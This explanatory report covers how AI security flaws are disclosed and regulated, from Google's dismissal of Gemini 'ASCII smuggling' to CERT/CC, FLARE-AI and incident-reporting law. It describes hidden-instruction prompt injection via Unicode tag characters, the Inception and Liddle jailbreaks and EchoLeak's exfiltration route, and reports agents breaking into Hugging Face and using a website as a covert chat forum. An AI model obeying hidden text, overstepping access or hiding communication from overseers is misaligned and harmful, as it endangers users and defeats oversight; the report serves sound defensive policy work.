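Google and Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, disagreed about who should deal with an attack on Google's Gemini assistant. In September 2025 Markopoulos told Google that Gemini would read instructions that its users couldn't see. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* reports that the attack used the Tags block of Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number.

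The Tags block contains an invisible twin for each ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark. Each twin's number is the ordinary character's number plus 917,504, so capital A is 65 and its twin is 917,569. An attacker can make a message disappear from the screen by replacing each character with its twin. A model works with the numbers rather than what the screen shows, so it may read the hidden message as easily as a visible one. This resembles white text on a white background, except that changing the colours or selecting the text won't reveal it.

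Markopoulos's main concern was Gemini's access to Google Workspace, the company's email, calendar and office software. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, written under the name vict0ni, he described a calendar invitation titled "Meeting" that also contained hidden characters. The person who opens the invitation sees nothing wrong, but Gemini also processes the hidden text when it reads the event aloud as a personal assistant, so an attacker can impersonate somebody else.

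Google declined to treat this as a security bug. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reasoning that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". Social engineering means tricking a person instead of breaking into a system. On this view, Gemini may pass on a lie, but the lie causes harm only if the user believes it and acts on it. A scammer who can't hide the lie in invisible characters can write it in visible ones, so removing invisible characters would leave people about as easy to fool.

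FireTail pointed out that people can learn to distrust a suspicious email, but they can't inspect text that never appears on the screen. They may also trust a summary from their own assistant more than a message from a stranger. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) concluded that Google had placed the responsibility on the end user, the one party unable to detect the attack. FireTail's tests also suggested that a defence was possible, because ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok were vulnerable.

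A filter for these characters would be simple to write, because they all lie within one short range of numbers. It would need an exception for the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. FireTail sells AI security, so it gains from alarm about such flaws, but anyone can check this point.

The disagreement is about whether the hidden text can only change what Gemini tells the user. If so, Google's description is defensible, though its conclusion that a fix would be useless still seems too strong. If the text can also make Gemini send out private data without the user's help, the description is wrong, because nobody has to be tricked. Google does have defences against such leaks. Tenable's *The Trifecta* found that Gemini's links pass through a Google address, that Gemini cuts off suspicious output, and that it sometimes refuses to answer when it detects an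 injected prompt. Tenable still found three other flaws in Gemini products, and Google fixed all of them. Google therefore accepts some reports of this kind, and its refusal here was a judgement about which ones qualify.

The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drew the boundary differently from Google. In *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), it classed the case as an AI incident because attackers could use the flaw to steal data and Google's refusal to fix it didn't remove the harm. But the entry names no victim, and an exploitable flaw is normally classed as a vulnerability, not an incident, until someone exploits it.

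FireTail returned to the subject in January 2026 with *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs*, which builds on work by Paul Butler and describes a way to hide malicious text inside an emoji. A filter for the Tags block alone would presumably miss it, which partly supports Google's doubts about fixing one trick at a time. FireTail addressed its summary to chief information security officers, who work for the deployers. Deployers can strip odd characters from incoming email or disconnect an assistant from the calendar, but they can't change how Gemini processes text.

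### Who should bear the cost

Two ideas about fairness underlie the dispute. One is that whoever can fix a problem most cheaply should do so, and the other is that whoever profits from a system should pay for the harm it causes. Both sound reasonable, but they often lead to different answers about who is responsible for prompt injection.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 companies use assistants built on one developer's model. Each company loses £20,000 a year to one successful prompt injection, for a total of £20 million. A better filter would cost the developer £1 million a year and stop half of the attacks. Tighter limits on what the assistants can open and send would cost each company £3,000 a year and reduce the damage from each successful attack by 80%.

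| Measures taken | Cost of measures | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | £0 | £20 million | £20 million |
| Developer's filter | £1 million | £10 million | £11 million |
| Companies' limits | £3 million | £4 million | £7 million |
| Both | £4 million | £2 million | £6 million |

The developer has the cheapest measure and the companies have the more effective one, and both are needed to reach the lowest total cost. It therefore makes more sense to ask who can carry out each measure most cheaply, as in the table of layers, than to ask who can fix prompt injection as a whole. The developer should build the filter, since it would be wasteful for 1,000 companies to each build their own. Only the companies know what their assistants need, so they should set the limits.

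The filter would save £10 million if it were the only measure, but the customers would get those savings. A developer that doesn't share the losses has a reason to spend the £1 million only if customers would otherwise leave, or if a law or contract makes it pay.

The profit principle deals with incentives better but is a poor guide to who should act. Suppose the insurer saves £200,000 a year in staff time with its assistant and pays the developer £20,000. The insurer gains £180,000 and the developer gains at most £20,000, so if they split losses in proportion to those gains, the insurer bears 90%. That gives the insurer a strong reason to keep the assistant away from settlement files, but it also makes the insurer pay most of the cost of a weakness in the model that only the developer can reduce.

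The conflict is sharpest for open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from the insurer's use of it, so under the profit principle the insurer bears the whole burden. But the developer could have better protected every user at once by training the model to resist more attacks before releasing it. Thousands of users would spend far more doing that training separately, and most wouldn't know how. If the developer were liable for all of them, it might stop releasing models, which would also hurt careful users.

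Assigning responsibility by cost alone has the opposite weakness. If the developer had to compensate every customer because its filter was the cheapest measure, the insurer could connect the assistant to more and more files at the developer's expense. A reasonable compromise would give each preventive task to whoever can do it most cheaply, and leave the remaining losses mainly with the organisation that decides how much access the assistant has. The developer would share those losses if it had skipped a cheap and effective measure.

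In the Gemini case, both principles place responsibility mostly on Google, which, unlike an ordinary user, benefits from people using its assistant and can filter the characters in one place. The remaining question is whether the filter would prevent enough harm to be worth having. Since it would cost so little, Google would need to show that it prevents almost no harm to justify leaving it out.

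## How a newly found weakness is reported and fixed

Markopoulos's invisible instructions worked on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, which belong to three companies. A researcher who finds such an attack has to decide whom to tell, how, and when it is safe to publish. For ordinary software, researchers follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure, in which they report a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and publish it once those people have had time to do so. AI companies have adopted parts of this procedure, but many refuse reports about jailbreaks, and few seem to share what they learn with competitors.

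### The procedure for ordinary software

A researcher who finds a flaw in web server software that five companies include in their products could write to all five herself. If she doesn't know whom to contact, or gets no reply, she can go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated such cases since 1988.

CERT/CC tries to confirm the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. If it accepts, it contacts the five companies and starts planning a public notice. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes the notice 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if criminals are already exploiting the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an industry standard. A company that disagrees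 with the assessment can have its own statement included in the notice.

The flaw also needs a CVE identifier. Many software companies are authorized to assign these for their own products, and CERT/CC prefers that they do so. If none of the five can or will assign one, CERT/CC does.

CERT/CC presses companies to fix a weakness by setting a date to publish it, since it can't order anyone to write a patch. A company that has done nothing after 45 days will have to explain why to its customers.

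### Two jailbreaks and eight companies

David Kuszmar, a researcher who found a ChatGPT jailbreak called Time Bandit, got through to OpenAI only with a coordinator's help. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies, and that several US authorities, including the FBI, showed no interest. A second attempt, with the news site BleepingComputer, also failed. The coordinator CERT/CC then reached OpenAI, which thanked Kuszmar and, according to CERT/CC, mitigated the problem.

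He next reported a jailbreak called Inception, which affected far more companies. The user asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario, and then a second scenario inside it in which the safeguards don't apply. Another researcher, Jacob Liddle, reported a jailbreak that starts by asking the model how it should *not* answer a request. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists products from eight companies as vulnerable to Inception, and all but Meta's as vulnerable to Liddle's method. Almost identical wording worked on all the affected products.

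CERT/CC published its notice on 25 April 2025, with a record of whom it had told:

| Company | Date told | Days before publication | Statement on record |
|---|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | No |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | No |
| X | 8 April | 17 | No |
| Microsoft | No entry | – | – |

The notice is hard to use. According to its text, various companies had supplied statements and changed their services, but the only statement on record is DeepSeek's. DeepSeek called Inception a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The record lists DeepSeek as "not affected", although the text includes it among the affected services. CERT/CC also publishes a version for automated tools. Its status field lists only DeepSeek's product, also as not affected, so a program checking that field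 for products at risk would find none.

An insurer whose assistant ran on one of these models couldn't tell from the notice whether its supplier had fixed the problem. If the flaw had been in a web server, the insurer could have compared version numbers. But a developer can change a hosted model at any time without telling customers. Testing the jailbreak doesn't settle the question either, because a failed attempt may mean that the developer has fixed the weakness or only that the model's answers vary.

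It can also be hard to tell what a researcher has found. DeepSeek dismissed the supposed internal settings in the report as hallucinations, meaning the model had made them up. The same doubt arose when Adam Uzonyi told OpenAI that ChatGPT had shown him other people's private data. In *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), he calls this difficulty "hallucination–breach ambiguity". A reporter who sees a stranger's medical details can't check whether the stranger exists, but the developer can search its records. By Uzonyi's own account, OpenAI's programme reopened his report, validated it and paid him $2,000.

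### Carnegie Mellon's response team for AI

The university has a specialist team for such cases, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that in the summer of 2023, researchers at the university's Software Engineering Institute saw an urgent need for a group to work out how to respond to attacks on AI. The resulting team analyses attacks and vulnerabilities, does research, and draws on experts from across the university.

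AISIRT belongs to the same institute as CERT/CC and shares its reporting form. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* invites anyone who discovers a vulnerability in an AI system, or an attack on one, to use the form. The insurer could therefore report the malicious email itself. But AISIRT doesn't monitor anyone's assistant, so it relies on others to notice attacks.

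The team also lacks a regulator's powers. CERT/CC's notices carry the words "Sponsored by CISA", the US cybersecurity agency, but sponsorship doesn't entitle the team to demand a developer's logs, test an unreleased model or fine a company that ignores it. It has to rely on persuasion and CERT/CC's publication date.

That date puts less pressure on an AI company. Publication helps the web server's customers because they can install a patch or switch the server off. When CERT/CC publishes a jailbreak, attackers learn the method, while customers of a hosted model have to wait for the developer to fix it. The people at risk may not be customers, since a phishing email written with a jailbroken chatbot can go to anyone. CERT/CC described both jailbreaks in general terms, which limits the danger but makes it harder for a deployer to test its own system.

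### What AI companies agree to hear about

Most researchers start with the company whose model they have broken, if it has a way to receive reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies from lists of AI products compiled by the research firm Gartner. Of these, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, not even an email address for security problems. Another 40% ran bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, and 16% had programmes that accept reports without paying. The remaining 21 offered only a contact address or a similar channel.

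Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model developers did better than the rest, with about half mentioning such risks and only 8% lacking a channel for reporting weaknesses. Among companies selling data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel, though many of those products are also harder for attackers to reach.

The researchers then counted which weaknesses the policies accepted. The numbers are small, because most policies name only a few types:

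| Type of weakness | Policies that address it | Policies that accept it | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 7 | 1 | 14% |

If two more companies had accepted jailbreak reports, the share accepting them would have risen from 27% to 45%. Even so, only three of the 264 companies explicitly invited such reports. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it in practice. Cursor's developer, for example, has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code through the coding tool, although its policy doesn't mention such flaws. But a researcher who reports a flaw that the policy doesn't mention has to guess how the company will respond.

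Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. OpenAI similarly argued that problems with a model's behaviour aren't separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. Other companies cited low risk or said the behaviour was hard to reproduce.

The harm from a jailbreak often falls on people outside the session. CERT/CC mentions weapons, phishing emails and malicious code in its notice. However, a jailbreak usually doesn't expose other users' data, and the company can reasonably ignore one that only produces a rude poem.

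The argument that jailbreaks are impossible to prevent completely is weaker. Nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely either, yet 10 of the 14 policies that mention it accept reports. A company can also block a particular jailbreak without being able to block them all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better reporting programmes, but CERT/CC also says in its notice that companies changed their services in response to the reports.

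The accepted attacks seem to differ from the excluded ones in whom they harm. Model extraction takes the developer's intellectual property and prompt injection harms its customers, while a jailbreak mostly endangers outsiders. Companies may also fear getting too many reports, since many people can produce a minor jailbreak in an afternoon. That justifies a high threshold for jailbreak reports, but not excluding all of them.

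### Bounties that require silence

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that researchers have to be accepted into these programmes and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. OpenAI's covers their prompts, their findings and the company's replies.

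These agreements are a particular problem when an attack works on several developers' models. A researcher who reports it to OpenAI may not be free to tell Google, and OpenAI might not tell Google either. Keeping the exact prompts secret makes sense while the attack still works, but coordinated disclosure normally limits the secrecy to a few months and lets the researcher warn other affected companies in the meantime.

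Anthropic runs a more open programme. Anyone can report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies. They may also publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it opened the programme because of outside pressure, after concern about the model's hacking abilities reportedly led the US government to suspend access to the model. They would like similar programmes for other dangers.

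OpenAI has also widened its programme. According to Cyber Security News' *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty to Detect AI-Specific Vulnerabilities*, a public bounty now covers abuse risks that don't count as conventional security flaws, and the company's safety and security teams sort the reports together. This should reduce the chance that each team refers a researcher to the other.

Elsewhere a report may get no substantive reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. His evidence included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. Google directs users to feedback buttons in its products, where they can mark an answer as unsafe but can't explain the method that produced it. Companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a record showing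 that they knew about a danger could later help someone sue them for negligence.

Even a company that replies decides for itself how serious the jailbreak is, usually by criteria it doesn't publish. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale for jailbreaks related to hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further, with an independent body that grades reports, notifies every affected developer at once and publishes how long repairs take. CERT/CC already does some of this, but it doesn't pay researchers, and it called both systemic jailbreaks "low severity on their own".

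### One report for everyone: FLARE-AI

A simpler improvement is to make reports easier to send. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and public databases of AI incidents. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight had arrangements to share reports with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers passed them to competitors.

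Long forms don't always include the most useful questions. Developers need to know which version of a model the researcher used and whether they reached it through a website, a direct connection or another company's product, but most forms collect only the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the researcher has published the flaw or plans to, although a flaw that is already public is more urgent.

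Between June and August 2025 the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. People who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted detail. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had previously found, and asked for additions such as an "unknown" option.

The result is FLARE-AI, a free, open-source website that guides users through reporting a flaw in eight steps. Suppose Kuszmar had used it to report Inception. The first step asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site stops the process and directs the user to the appropriate authorities. Inception had no known victim but clear potential for abuse, so FLARE-AI would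 presumably treat it as a vulnerability and skip questions meant for accidents.

In the second step, Kuszmar would enter his contact details, unless he preferred to stay anonymous, and select the affected systems. He would then describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it, provide evidence, and state the likely harm and his plans for publication. The site also displays the selected systems' usage policies, so he could cite a rule the model's answer had broken. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has 30.

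In the last step, FLARE-AI produces a report that both people and software can read. It suggests recipients based on the earlier answers, and Kuszmar could remove some or add others. He could also download the report and send it himself, because FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. A central collection of unfixed flaws would be a tempting target for attackers.

The paper includes a sample report about the model extraction attack by Carlini and colleagues. The report explains that the attack combined two features of OpenAI's programming interface, so a recipient would know which features to restrict. A form asking only for the model's name would not have revealed this.

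Reports sent to CERT/CC enter the same system it uses for ordinary software. CERT/CC staff and AISIRT review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with every affected company, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, said that people who report a problem in one model aren't checking whether other companies' products share it. FLARE-AI's connection to CERT/CC would give that task to people who can do it.

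FLARE-AI was still a demonstration version when it launched in July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, said that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. FLARE-AI's makers don't appear to have since published figures on how many reports people have filed or how many flaws those reports have helped to fix. The paper leaves the effect on reporting rates and repair times to future research.

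FLARE-AI also can't make a company act on the reports it receives. It could deliver a jailbreak report to Google in seconds, and Google could still decide that jailbreaks are out of scope. Easier reporting may also lengthen companies' queues of reports. Naz Bozdemir of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, wrote in *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them* (2025) that valid AI-related reports had already more than tripled in a year. Some of the researchers consulted on FLARE-AI warned that many reports would differ only slightly in wording, and suggested using software to group similar ones.

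### EchoLeak, from report to fix

EchoLeak, the attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files, was handled much more like an ordinary software flaw. Aim Security had to tell only one company, Microsoft, and reported the flaw to it privately in January 2025.

In Reddy and Gujral's reconstruction, the attack relied on two gaps besides the Teams address that let the data out and the classifier that missed the email. The link filter missed a link to an outside address in Copilot's answer because the link was written in an unusual format. The link pointed to an image, so the employee's Copilot window loaded it without a click.

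Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and it became public in June as CVE-2025-32711. Aim Security waited longer than CERT/CC usually does. CERT/CC's usual 45 days, counted from even the last day of January, would have ended in mid-March, well before the fix was ready. Publishing then would have put pressure on Microsoft but also told attackers how to read Copilot customers' files. Because Aim Security waited, customers kept using the assistant for months without knowing about the risk. An insurer that had known could have kept strangers' emails away from Copilot.

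Other companies also sell assistants that read email and display images. The CVE identifier refers to Microsoft's product, so engineers at those companies would have had to study the research to learn that they should check their own assistants.

### Whether a jailbreak should get a CVE identifier

EchoLeak received a CVE identifier, but the two systemic jailbreaks have only CERT/CC's own case number, VU#667211. CERT/CC's policy is to get a CVE identifier for every "eligible" vulnerability it coordinates. It doesn't explain in its notice why these two have none.

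One objection to giving jailbreaks CVE identifiers is that an entry is most useful when people can tell an affected product from a repaired one. Suppose a jailbreak works in 60% of attempts, and retraining the model reduces that to 5%. The developer could call this a successful fix, but an attacker could still expect to succeed about once in every twenty attempts. The retrained model may also have no new version number to distinguish it from the old one. And if every new wording of a jailbreak counted as a separate vulnerability, the list could grow without limit.

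The people who run the list are already struggling with their workload. Participants at a July 2026 forum said it was hard to sustain because AI tools were finding so many possible flaws in ordinary software (CVE Program, 2026). Many of the reports were duplicates or false alarms. The forum wasn't about jailbreaks, but adding jailbreaks to the list would give the same people more to check.

Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security took a more relaxed view, telling the forum that CVE exists to solve a naming problem and that a longer list doesn't by itself mean more danger. By the same reasoning, an identifier for Inception would let eight developers and thousands of deployers be sure they meant the same attack, and it wouldn't have to imply that a patch exists. McIlvenny likewise wants to use CVE identifiers and public notices to reach companies that build products on other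 people's models; a private report to the developer might never reach them.

Nobody can count AI vulnerabilities consistently because there is no agreement on which flaws to include. Longpre and colleagues mention only two CVE entries related to machine learning. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counted four AI-related entries for 2024, all prompt injections, and 13 for part of 2025, three of them prompt injections. It adds that some security companies report far more because they include any flaw in a product that uses AI.

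Some researchers would rather use a broader category than stretch the existing one. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes that developers publish what a model is meant to do, and that reporters show where it departs from this. An adjudication process would decide which reports are valid. The organisers of a public hacking event at the DEF CON security conference tried this in 2024, with an independent panel to settle disputes. This approach can handle a jailbreak that works only some of the time, because the reporter must supply statistical evidence instead of a single screenshot.

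The evaluator Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* classifies a weakness as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause real harm, and it has a feasible technical fix. Transluce includes universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, and treats most other misbehaviour as "behavioral flaws". But a universal jailbreak may not have a complete fix, so this example doesn't easily meet the third condition.

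CVE identifiers seem well suited to cases like EchoLeak, where a weakness in a model lets an attacker do something specific to a particular product. A jailbreak that works on many models also needs a common name, but a useful entry would have to include a test for the jailbreak and its success rate against each developer's models over time. CVE entries aren't designed to hold that information. CERT/CC's case numbers could serve as the names if CERT/CC could get developers to supply the success rates.

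### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who tests a model for harmful answers may be breaking its terms of use, even if she intends to report what she finds. Some companies therefore offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules of the reporting programme. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't, and companies with no policy offer none.

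The promise usually covers only permitted research. If a company excludes jailbreaks from its programme, a researcher who reports one may lose the protection along with the reward. The rules can also be vague. One policy prohibits anything that could harm the company's language models, which might include the test a researcher wants to run. Others require researchers to obey all applicable laws without naming them, and they may not know which country's laws apply.

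A company can promise not to sue a researcher, but that promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. If an attack passes through a model into a separate email service, the researcher needs permission from both the model's provider and the email service. US copyright rules contain limited exemptions for security research, but they don't remove the risk of breaking a contract.

In March 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* called for stronger protection for researchers who report flaws, bounties for a wider range of flaws, and a centre to coordinate disclosure. It also recommended that every provider let outsiders report anonymously and stay in contact while the provider works on the fix. Anonymity protects researchers whom a company might threaten, but it makes it harder to pay them or check their claims.

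No company can grant legal protection for some kinds of material. Possessing child sexual abuse images, or sending them to the developer as evidence, can be a crime even for someone who made a model produce them only to prove that it would. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 reporting systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on this. Child-safety organisations advised Longpre's team that reporters should send any evidence to the competent authorities and tell the developer only which model was affected.

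## Incident reports: legal duties and public databases

Researchers who find a weakness can choose whether to report it, but an organisation that has suffered an attack may have a legal duty to tell an authority. Suppose the insurer's analysts discover at nine on Monday morning that the settlement file has gone to a stranger. The laws that require the most of the insurer cover computer systems and personal data in general and barely mention AI. The new AI laws mostly concern developers and disasters.

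### What the insurer has to report

The file almost certainly contains personal data. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation in charge of such data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The insurer would have until nine on Thursday. This duty applies however the data was stolen, so the insurer doesn't have to decide whether a prompt injection is a vulnerability.

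Insurers and banks also fall under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to report major computer incidents to their regulator, usually within 24 hours, though the theft of a single file may not count as major. Hospitals, power companies and many others have similar duties under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the NIS2 timetable: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report up to a month after that. NIS2 covers incidents that have caused or could cause severe disruption to a service.

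All these periods start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. If the file left from the supplier's servers, as in ShadowLeak, the insurer might never find out. The GDPR partly addresses this by requiring a supplier that processes data for the insurer to tell it about a breach without undue delay, but only once the supplier has noticed the breach.

The main reporting rules compare as follows:

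| Rule | Who reports | To whom | First report due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisation in charge of personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours | In force |
| DORA | Financial firms | Financial regulator | Usually 24 hours | In force |
| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors | National response team or authority | 24 hours | In force through national laws |
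| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | National response team and EU cybersecurity agency | 24 hours | Reporting duty set to start on 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 55, with code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days | In force |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually a national market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days | In force, with little to apply to |
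| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US critical infrastructure act | Companies in critical sectors | CISA | 72 hours | Depends on CISA's final rule |

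Some of these duties may change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, proposed amendments to the GDPR and NIS2 were still under negotiation after the changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026. In the United States, Congress passed the critical infrastructure act in 2022 but left the details to CISA. The agency proposed a rule in 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. Companies have no duty under the act until a final rule takes effect.

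### Developers of the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers sign voluntarily, sets deadlines for these reports. A developer has two days to report if its model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These deadlines apply even if the developer only reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

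The code counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, whether an outsider or the model itself moves them out of secure storage. This adds to the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident, which lists deaths, damage and violated rights but not stolen weights. The first report must cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of the incident's resolution, a final report that also covers the root cause and the inputs involved. Developers must keep their records of the incident for five years, whereas some store ordinary prompts for only 30 days.

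The Commission has published a template for these reports. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this principle will hold in practice.

The first known cases under Article 55 involved AI systems that acted against others, not attacks on AI, but they show how much the duty to report depends on the developer's judgement. OpenAI reported to the AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026), OpenAI filed no report about agents that had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, or about others that had used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. Independent researchers disclosed the RubyGems case. OpenAI said its agents had used the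 registry for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

The law doesn't make clear how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret the duty to report narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

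The AI Office can request information without waiting for incident reports. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports. The need to ask suggests that the reports the Commission had received didn't give it a full count.

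### High-risk systems

Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But as with the monitoring duty in Article 72, providers will have little to report before December 2027 because the other high-risk rules have been postponed.

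The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 confirms that the Act requires only serious incidents to be reported, not ordinary ones. The harm must also arise while people use the system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A provider could argue that an ingenious jailbreak was unforeseeable, but this would be hard to maintain if the method had been online for months.

A bank that discovered an attack on its high-risk credit-scoring system would have to inform the provider within 24 hours. If the provider didn't answer within another 24 hours, the provider's reporting duties would pass to the bank. The provider must also tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The draft's examples of alterations include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. Engineers might want to make these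 changes while an attack is under way. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so the sensible course is to send one at once and then change the system.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

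Developers must report four kinds of event. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. Theft alone does not have to be reported. The second is loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means that a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only the fourth requires no actual harm, and it concerns the model's own conduct rather than an attacker's.

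Members of the public can also file reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review those from developers and may review the others.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Davis Polk, a law firm, says the changes bring the act closer to California's. The most important remaining difference for reporting is the deadline. Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), gives developers 72 hours after determining that a critical safety incident has occurred. On that wording, a developer that takes three weeks to determine this could still report on time. IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher,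 notes that private parties can't sue under the act, so the insurer could only ask the state to pursue a developer that didn't report.

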